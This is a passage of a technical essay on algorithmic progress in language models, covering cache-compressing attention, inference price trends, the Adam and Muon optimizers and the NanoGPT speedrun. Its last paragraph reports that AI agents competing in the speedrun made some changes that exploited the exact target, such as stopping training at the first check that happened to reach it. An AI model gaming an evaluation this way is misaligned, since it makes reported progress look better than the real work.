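DeepSeek estimates that, for a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache, even though V4-Pro activates more parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further step, in which several layers share cached keys and values and the model stores them as 4-bit numbers. The table compares these designs' caches.

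| Design | Bytes per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, 64 key-value heads | 2,621,440 | 344 GB |
| 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (Llama 3 70B) | 327,680 | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.12 GB |

DeepSeek reports a total reduction of 437-fold since its first model. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for up to a factor of 4, and the figures for the two newest models exclude the fixed-size store for recent tokens. Still, the successive reductions do not appear to be getting smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers had exhausted transformer design by the early 2020s.

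The effect of the compression on quality is less clear. V4.1-Flash does better overall than V4-Flash, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters (552 billion against 284 billion) and trained on more tokens (45 trillion against 32 trillion). Those advantages could easily hide a small loss from compression. Singh warns that methods which permanently discard tokens can fail abruptly when an answer depends on a discarded passage. Selecting tokens afresh for each query avoids this, but it saves only reading time, because the whole cache has to stay in memory. DeepSeek's design combines selection with merging, so it also saves memory, at the risk of blurring details.

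Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. If the weight on an earlier token is simply the product $q \cdot k_j$, without the exponential, the sum over all earlier tokens can be rearranged:

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

The bracketed term is a fixed-size matrix that the model updates with each new token. With a head dimension of 128, it holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. It can't preserve every detail of a book, so linear attention tends to be weaker at finding a specific earlier passage.

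Hybrid models such as Kimi Linear, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next use variants of linear attention in three layers out of four and full attention in the fourth. This cuts the part of the cache that grows with the length of the text to a quarter, while the full-attention layers can still look up any earlier token. DeepSeek has so far preferred sparse attention, though Zhao and colleagues name linear-time methods as another possible way to handle very long texts efficiently. Capable developers still disagree about this basic choice, which suggests that this part of the design is far from settled.

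### Three measures of progress

Whether this work counts as algorithmic progress depends on the measure, since the same change can do well on one and badly on another. One measure is the training compute needed to reach a target, which most studies of compute-equivalent gain use. Another is the time or money that a training run or a query takes on particular chips. A third is the resources a trained model uses at inference to complete a task to a given standard.

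| Change | Training compute to a target | Training cost on given hardware | Inference cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Unchanged | Lower | Lower for long prompts |
| Grouped-query attention | About the same | About the same | Much lower for long texts |
| Mixture-of-experts | Much lower | Lower, but by less | Lower if there is enough memory |
| Overtraining a small model | Higher | Higher | Lower |

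Of the three, cost on given hardware is the hardest to generalize, because the limiting factor differs between systems. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication between chips would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user on an ordinary cluster network. On a system with much faster links, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. A method that reduces communication would be valuable on the first system but might make little difference on the second.

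Inference cost matters most for a takeoff, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research themselves. If the cost per task halves, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce in Forethought's toy model. Cheaper inference also helps reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at each problem and training rewards the good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls inference efficiency the ideal measure for this purpose and gives it half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, splitting the rest among three other measures. But cheaper inference doesn't directly provide more compute for training experiments, so research output could grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

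### The price of a given score

The best evidence on inference cost comes from prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use a great many of them. They then fitted

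$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2\,t$$

where $s$ is the benchmark score and $t$ is time, so $\beta_2$ measures how fast the price of a given score changes. In their main analysis they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and offer them as a service, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Open-weight prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts.

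The hardware adjustment seems slightly too large. It is based on a 30 per cent yearly fall in cost, but the title of the cited source refers to a 30 per cent yearly rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the GPQA estimate from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters much more. Across all the open-weight models in the GPQA data, the price of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and after the hardware adjustment there was no measurable algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that buyers choose the best deals and that other models may be designed for purposes besides achieving benchmark scores cheaply. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure describes progress only among the best deals.

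Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the leading models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Each year, a fixed stock of chips could therefore run many more copies of the previous year's best model, but possibly fewer copies of the current best. Controlling for price roughly halved the rate of improvement over time on GPQA, but had a much smaller effect in mathematics.

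### Distillation and cheaper models

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to distillation from ever better large models, which lets small models reach scores they previously could not. On this account, inference gets cheaper every year even without improvements to attention or any other part of the design.

One reader objected that distillation gave small models a large one-time gain, after which the small and large models of each generation should improve in step. Byrnes replied with the example of a small model fixed at 50 billion parameters. If a better teacher produces a better student of that size, then each new teacher lets a smaller student match any given score, so the compute needed to run a model with that score keeps falling. The reader accepted this for models of a fixed size.

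The price data fit this explanation. The price of the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold, as one would expect if small models quickly catch up with the largest. Gundlach and colleagues mention both distillation and mixture-of-experts as possible reasons, but no one has measured how much each contributed. These prices would hardly reflect attention savings on the long documents and multi-hour tasks for which DeepSeek designed its recent models, because the benchmarks' short science questions don't require a large cache.

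If Byrnes is right, the threefold rate is a poor guide to a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. Teachers have so far improved partly because training compute has grown rapidly. Without that growth, they could improve only through better software or data, so their students would probably improve more slowly.

### The ceiling on hardware optimization

Much efficiency work fits a model to particular chips through faster programs, lower precision and better ways of splitting work between machines. Byrnes argues that such gains cannot compound indefinitely. A chip can't use more than 100 per cent of its capacity, so a training run that already achieves 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Numbers can't shrink below one bit, so lower precision can shrink a 4-bit cache at most fourfold. He guesses that optimization might improve a careless first version by a factor of 20, and still give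 perhaps a factor of 3 many months later, but he rejects the idea of a tenfold gain every two years.

Memory management for the cache has little room left to improve. Servers once reserved a large block of memory in advance for every conversation and, according to Singh, wasted 60 to 80 per cent of it. Allocating memory in small blocks as a conversation grows cut the waste to below 4 per cent. This at least doubled the usable share, but a perfect method could now add only about another 4 per cent.

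Engineers still have plenty to do, because each new generation of chips and each larger cluster creates new bottlenecks. Byrnes gives the example of a developer that buys more chips, sees utilization fall from 60 to 40 per cent because of communication delays, and then restores it to 60. Utilization hasn't changed over the whole period, so counting the repair as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain on top of the new chips counts the same improvement twice. In one reader's comparison of large training runs, utilization varied by less than a factor of two over six years, which is consistent with this account.

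The ceiling applies to a fixed computation, and the attention variants change the computation. Better code could not have made an H100 read 344 GB from its memory as quickly as 9 GB, but latent attention made most of the reading unnecessary. Byrnes puts such methods in a separate category and says he doesn't know how to quantify them.

Even so, shrinking the cache has diminishing returns. Singh finds that compressing it barely speeds up generation when reading the model's weights takes most of the time. With 4-bit weights, V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main parameters would occupy 276 GB, as much memory as the long-range caches of about 310 conversations of a million tokens each. Another fourfold reduction in the cache would save far less memory per conversation than the reduction from 344 to 43 GB did. Further large savings would have to come from the weights or from using fewer tokens per task.

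## Adam and the newer optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. A better one makes training cheaper but does not change the finished model's speed or memory use. For about a decade, developers of language models relied on Adam and its close variant AdamW. Researchers proposed many replacements, but Muon, which appeared in 2024, was the first that developers of very large models adopted. Either there was little left to gain over Adam, or researchers were bad at recognising gains.

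### Adam and AdamW

For each batch of text, training computes a gradient $g$, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights. It often replaces the latest gradient with momentum, a running average of recent gradients. But gradients can differ in size by orders of magnitude between parts of a transformer, so a learning rate that suits one part may be far too small for another.

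Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, adjusts the step for each weight. It keeps two running averages, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and moves each a little towards the newest value before it changes the weight $w$:

$$m \leftarrow m + (1-\beta_1)(g - m) \qquad\qquad v \leftarrow v + (1-\beta_2)(g^2 - v)$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

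The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are close to 1, the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has one of 0.001, SGD moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so it moves both by about $\eta$.

AdamW (2019) adds weight decay by also subtracting $\eta\lambda w$ at each step. The original Adam could include a similar penalty in the gradient, but dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ then distorted it.

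### The gap between Adam and SGD

Before about 2018, many researchers preferred SGD with momentum because the networks it trained tended to do better on new data. Transformers changed this because people found them nearly impossible to train with SGD. Two proposed explanations are that SGD learns rare words very slowly and that a transformer's layers differ too much for a single learning rate.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that much of the gap between Adam and SGD depends on the batch size. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned both optimizers. With 64 texts of 512 tokens in each batch, SGD with momentum performed about as well as Adam, but it fell behind as they raised the batch size to 1,024 texts. With very small batches and long training, SGD did better than Adam even at 1 billion parameters.

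That last run used about 16,000 tokens per update. According to *Dion* (2025), a paper on optimizers for large clusters, Meta's Llama 3 405B used 16 million. Developers need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so tuning closes the gap only at batch sizes too small to be practical for them. At their scale, Adam's main benefit is that it makes good use of large batches.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold gain over SGD with batches of only about 8,000 tokens, a size at which SGD should have done well. The short training may explain the gain, since Srećković and colleagues found that SGD catches up as the number of updates grows. In a separate experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes with both optimizers and found that loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate, although training with SGD was less stable. They take this as evidence that the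 gain from a better optimizer may be constant across model sizes.

However, their models were very small, and their standard recipe uses batches of about 16,000 tokens at every model size. Large developers use far larger batches for their biggest models. If the gap widens with batch size, it could be much larger for them than in this experiment.

### A weak baseline for the challengers

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers that reportedly trained faster than AdamW: eight were said to be twice as fast, one three times and one 1.4 times. Yet almost no developer had adopted any of them for a large model.

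Many of the comparisons used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Their tuned AdamW for a model of similar size used 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value. A typical claimed gain was therefore no larger than the gain from tuning AdamW's learning rate.

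The mistake could be hard to spot. The researchers behind Sophia, one of the ten, did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speed-up for models below 500 million parameters.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives, using models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Each optimizer needed its own settings; for example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. They compared models only at the end of training, because an optimizer that leads early can fall behind once the learning rate drops.

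The largest measured speed-up was 1.4-fold. Optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately, as Adam does, averaged less than 1.2-fold. Those that treat a weight matrix as a whole, including Muon and SOAP, reached about 1.3-fold at the smaller model sizes.

### How Muon works

Muon came out of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It replaces AdamW only for the weight matrices inside the transformer blocks. AdamW usually still handles the token vectors, the output layer and the normalization scales.

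Muon first adds the new gradient matrix $G_t$ to a decaying sum of earlier ones, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, with $\mu$ usually 0.95.

Second, it makes $M_t$ approximately orthogonal. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, called singular values. In a gradient matrix, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly changes the weights along those few. Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths nearly equal, which gives a matrix close to $UV^{\top}$.

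Finding $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides $M_t$ by its overall size to get $X$, then repeats this replacement five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each replacement changes a singular value $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ and does not change the directions. The table shows how two singular values change over the five rounds.

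| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The first direction starts out 50 times as strong as the second and ends up only about 1.1 times as strong. The results aren't exactly 1, but that doesn't seem to matter. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that ten rounds gave more accurate results than five but did not improve the model.

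Third, Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. Liu and colleagues, who work at Moonshot, made two changes to this step for larger models. They added weight decay, because some weights had grown too large in long runs. They also rescaled the update for a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(a,b)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

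where $O_t$ is the orthogonalized matrix. Without the square root, larger matrices would get smaller updates. The factor of 0.2 brings the updates to about the same size as AdamW's, so developers can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

### Shampoo and SOAP

The idea of treating a weight matrix as a whole is older than Muon. Shampoo, published in 2018, keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^{\top}$ and $R$ of $G^{\top}G$, which record how the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together. Its update is

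$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

If $L$ and $R$ come from the current gradient alone, this expression equals $UV^{\top}$. Shampoo without its averages therefore gives the same update as Muon without momentum, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. It uses $L$ and $R$ to rotate the gradient into coordinates where the correlations between rows and between columns nearly vanish, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. This gives SOAP a longer memory of past gradients than Muon, but requires much more storage. For a square weight matrix, AdamW stores two extra matrices of the same size and Muon stores one. SOAP stores AdamW's two plus $L$, $R$ and two rotation matrices.

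The extra memory may be worthwhile in long training runs. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of text. At eight times, SOAP and a related method called Kron did better.

### The size of Muon's gain

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot compared Muon with AdamW on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on roughly the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They estimated that Muon needed 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favoured AdamW if anything.

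But their search may have missed better settings for AdamW. They used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for a 545-million-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008 at a similar size. Differences between the setups could account for some of the gap.

Moonshot's curves also imply that Muon's gain over AdamW shrinks slowly with scale. Loss scales as compute to the power −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW. If these fits held at larger scales, the gain would fall from a factor of about 2 for Moonshot's largest models to about 1.4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. This extrapolation is very rough, because rounding alone could change the difference between the exponents by half.

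Wen and colleagues measured a much steeper decline. The speed-up of the best matrix methods fell from 1.3 or 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, with eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, Muon averaged 67.0 per cent on ten benchmarks and AdamW 67.2. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. These speed-ups count only tokens, not Muon's own computation, which can add several per cent, so a speed-up of 1.1 could almost disappear in practice.

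Wen and colleagues based the settings at 1.2 billion parameters on trends in the smaller models. They checked AdamW's settings with a full search but not Muon's, so Muon may have been at a disadvantage at the size where its lead seemed to vanish.

### Larger tests in 2026

Later experiments have not supported the prediction for 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total parameters, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW, and SOAP did slightly better than Muon once the team had fixed SOAP's instability at large batch sizes. The team set the learning rates by matching the size of the updates across optimizers, so some optimizers may not have had their best settings.

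The advantage was clearest with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse and the other two did not. Mixture-of-experts models make such batches more practical. If each token uses 6 of 512 experts, an average expert processes about 1.2 million of the 100 million tokens. The attention layers still process all of them, so the optimizer has to work well with the full batch there. Larger batches let a developer spread training over more chips and finish sooner. The compute-equivalent gain at a normal batch size does not include this benefit.

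The shrinking gain may also be partly fixable. In the sequel to the 2025 benchmark, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. In a transformer with normalization, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant often has little effect on the output, so the important quantity is how fast the matrix changes direction. Hyperball sets this speed directly, while weight decay controls it only indirectly, through the size of the weights.

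At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon alone again gained about 10 per cent over AdamW. With Hyperball it gained 20 to 30 per cent, and the gain grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the team chose the settings of both runs by hand.

Some of that gain may not be specific to Muon. On a public optimizer benchmark with a fixed small model, Hyperball reduced the number of steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875. Tuned Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the two losses differed by less than 0.001.

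### Training time and fine-tuning

Muon's extra computation matters most in small experiments. For a matrix whose shorter side is $m$, trained with $B$ tokens per batch, five rounds of Newton–Schulz increase training compute by a fraction of at most about $5m/B$. This bound is 0.5 per cent when $m$ = 16,384 and $B$ = 16 million, and 31 per cent when $m$ = 1,024 and $B$ = 16,384.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs that used equal data. But measured by training time, AdamW won on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took over half of the time. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. With settings picked at random from a fixed list, it fell 13.7 per cent short of its best result on average, compared with 7.5 per cent for AdamW.

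Muon is also harder than AdamW to distribute across large clusters. AdamW handles each weight separately, so developers can divide the weights among chips however they like, but Muon needs whole matrices. According to calculations in *Dion*, Moonshot's early implementation would repeat so much work across chips that the optimizer would become a bottleneck at the scale of Llama 3 405B. Khona and colleagues avoid much of this repetition by assigning complete layers to each chip.

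A lower pretraining loss may also fail to carry over to the finished model. Liu and colleagues pretrained two otherwise identical mixture-of-experts models, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both with each. These are the average scores on four tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 59.2 | 55.7 |
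| AdamW | 56.7 | 56.2 |

Muon's advantage appeared only when it was used for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon found a stronger effect in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better than the Muon models after fine-tuning, and larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. This could cancel much of Muon's benefit for the many developers who train far past the Chinchilla point.

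Some developers have nevertheless adopted Muon. Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip for Kimi K2. According to the project behind PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. As with attention residuals, adoption in models this large is evidence in the method's favour.

### Few gains left, or gains that went unnoticed

Optimizers that rescale each weight separately probably had few gains left. Many groups tried to improve on Adam, but after fair tuning their methods were only slightly faster. One would expect this if the line of research were fished out, although nobody has added up the effort spent on it.

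The history of matrix methods supports the other reading. Shampoo contained the central idea in 2018, six years before Muon. It required a lot of computation and was hard to run on large clusters, so developers had practical reasons to stay with AdamW. Weak baselines probably also contributed to the delay, because they made poor methods look twice as fast as AdamW. A developer who had seen several such speedup claims fail had good reason to ignore the next one, even if it was partly true.

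Still, the gain that developers overlooked was modest. Estimates for Muon range from a factor of about 1.1 to 2, similar to those for a single refinement of the transformer block. Tuning AdamW's learning rate gave a gain as large as the highest of these estimates, but mainly for researchers with poor baselines. Most large developers probably had that gain already, since they have much more reason to tune the learning rate before an expensive run.

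Researchers have since turned to improving Muon, and Khona and colleagues cite ten variants. The problem of poorly tuned baselines has returned, now with Muon as the baseline. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a method that varies the strength of Muon's weight decay during training. In small models, about 90 per cent of the method's reported advantage disappeared once ordinary weight decay was tuned equally carefully. The share that remained grew from about 10 to 21 per cent as the models became eight times as large, which even a careful test on small models alone would have missed.

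## The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its rules fix the training data, the hardware and the target, and nearly every record comes with its code and training logs. Outsiders have estimated how many hours of work went into the records. Because there are figures for both progress and effort, the speedrun is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of fishing-out.

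### The rules and the records

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the task of reaching a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. Contestants may change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training text. Because the final loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

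By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to an April 2026 analysis by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The average record made training about 4.6 per cent faster than the one before, but the gains varied widely.

| Records | Period | Minutes at start and end | Total gain in speed | Average gain per record |
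|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | June to November 2024 | 45 to 7.2 | 6.3× | 20% |
| 12 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 2.5× | 9% |
| 22 to 77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 2.1× | 1.3% |

(A change in the timing rules raised record 21 from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes.)

Gains per record fell partly because of how contestants grouped changes into records. Record 5, for example, combined four changes and cut the time by a third. But gains per month also fell. Training became 15 times as fast in the first eight months and only about twice as fast in the following year or so.

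The slowdown was uneven. The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, and the competition seemed saturated to one forum reader. Then the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind this drop, each saving between half a second and four seconds. Its author came up with most of the improvements after studying language models for about six months in his spare time. If a newcomer could do that, earlier contestants had not used up the available ideas, and the pause may simply have happened because too few people were trying.

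### Borrowed and invented ideas

With help from an AI model, METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the competition a factor of 1.6. Inventions account for about one-seventh of the total speedup, measured in doublings.

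Inventions became more common once contestants had borrowed most of the obvious techniques. METR counts one invention, the optimizer Muon, among the first 20 records, but classifies a third of the later records as inventions. However, the later inventions brought smaller gains. The record that introduced Muon made training 1.26 times as fast, while the 19 or so later inventions together added a further factor of about 1.27, or little more than 1 per cent each on average.

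A few records saved considerably more time. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) introduced an embedding for pairs of tokens, which gives the model additional learned information about each pair. This saved 5.1 seconds, and the same submission saved another half a second by fixing a bug from an earlier record.

The early records mostly show how far a GPT-2-style model had fallen behind published research. Rotary embeddings, for example, were three years old when they helped cut the training time from 45 to 31 minutes. The large gains of 2024 are therefore a poor baseline for judging how much harder new ideas have become to find.

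### The price of one per cent

In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of labour. It based the estimate on interviews and on a language model's assessments of every record.

METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 then estimated the hours behind each record from the code changes and the contributors' discussions. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent, but their total for the six records in the interviews was too low by a factor of 1.58. Multiplying the average by that factor gives about 16 hours per 1 per cent, or $2,400 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

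On this basis, the competition up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000. Only about $50,000 of that came before record 19, and in that period a 1 per cent improvement cost around $200. The cost then rose about twelvefold and, surprisingly, stayed at that level while the training time fell from 3 minutes to about 1.4. In the standard model, a constant cost for each proportional gain means that β is about zero, so improvements are not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

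The same figures can also be read as evidence of strong fishing-out. Between record 19 and April 2026, cumulative spending grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, while speed rose 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings. That gives a returns parameter r of about 0.5, well below the boundary of 1.

This second calculation treats the competition as if research had begun in May 2024. At $2,500 per 1 per cent gain, the gains up to record 19 would have cost about $660,000 instead of $50,000. The difference would fund a little over two years of work at METR's assumed salary, and inventing and developing the borrowed techniques probably took longer. Counting that work would remove the apparent twelvefold rise in cost. The rise is therefore weak evidence of fishing-out, because it coincides with contestants starting to make their own discoveries instead of borrowing techniques.

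The flat trend in effort required since then is also weak evidence, because the language model's estimates had little relation to the contributors' own. For one record, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40. Another problem is that METR left one contributor's background thinking and discussions out of the estimates for individual records. He put these at about 500 hours over the year, equal to almost a third of the estimated total for all contestants.

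Neither contributor interviewed thought experience had made improvements quicker to find. Their tools and intuition got better, but the remaining ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, ideas were being fished out even though the measured hours per improvement stayed flat. Improving AI assistants may also have kept the hours down. Separating these effects would require measuring contestants whose skill and tools stayed constant, which no one has done.

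### The cost of matching GPT-2

The competition's 31-fold gain in 22 months amounts to about 6.5-fold a year. METR cites separate analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that put the rate at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, measured in training FLOP. The difference comes mostly from the starting date. Because the first entry reproduced a model from 2019, Gundlach spreads the gain of about 30-fold over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year. This is a better estimate of how fast the field progressed, since many of the ideas the entries borrowed appeared between 2019 and 2024.

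Gundlach estimates that nearly all the saving in time came from doing fewer operations, and that everything else, such as faster code and lower-precision arithmetic, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition. Jordan's figures for the early records are broadly consistent with this. By the time training was 15 times as fast, it needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about 14 times fewer.

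But the 1.1-fold increase in chip utilization must be a net figure. Sharing Muon's calculations between chips, upgrading PyTorch and using 16-bit numbers for activations each produced a record in 2024, and together they made training 1.33 times as fast. Other changes probably offset much of this gain by adding operations that the chips perform less efficiently. Engineering work can therefore be valuable even when chip utilization hardly changes.

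The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, allows a comparison over a longer period. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes splits the 600-fold drop in training cost from GPT-2 ($43,000 in 2019) to nanochat ($73) into four factors, whose sizes he guesses. Gundlach similarly splits the earlier drop from GPT-2, rounded to $50,000, to Karpathy's 2024 reproduction, which cost $672.

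| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to nanochat | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 10 |
| Better data and use of data | 8 | 3 |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | none |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Total | 600 | about 75 |

The two splits are compatible, although neither is precise. Gundlach attributes none of the earlier fall in cost to the learning algorithm because the 2024 reproduction largely kept GPT-2's design. The cost fell another ninefold between that reproduction and nanochat, which is large enough to include Byrnes's factor of 5.

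Gundlach and Byrnes disagree most clearly about hardware, and Gundlach's figure looks too high. He assumes a peak speed for the H100 that is about twice what the chip can reach in ordinary 16-bit training. Halving that speed lowers his hardware factor to about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and raises the remainder, which he attributes to better use of the hardware, to about 4.5. His data factor is also rough, because no one outside OpenAI knows exactly how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Part of the data saving came from repeating the text less often, which uses data better but doesn't require better data.

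The speedrun excludes data improvements, since contestants can't change the text. Even so, its 31-fold gain is much larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han measured for public model recipes between 2019 and 2025. Contestants tune everything to one model size, one dataset and one loss target, while a public recipe has to work in a wider range of settings.

### AI agents in the competition

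AI agents have begun to set records, which could change how much effort it takes to find improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) still tested them on the easier task of reproducing known records. Each of its 19 tasks supplied the previous record's code and, in some versions, hints about the next improvement.

Four of the 77 records in METR's April analysis credit both an AI system and a human. METR rates the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, much like those in typical recent human records. But one system noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

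For its July analysis, METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78. After repeated checks, the gain was about 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, about 1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and zero for two older models. METR estimates that people could have gained 4 per cent for $10,000. It summarizes each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans and the agent would make equal progress. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

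The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human cost covers only labour, while experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs. METR also thinks its setup used chips wastefully. However, the two contributors interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training at the first check that happened to reach it.

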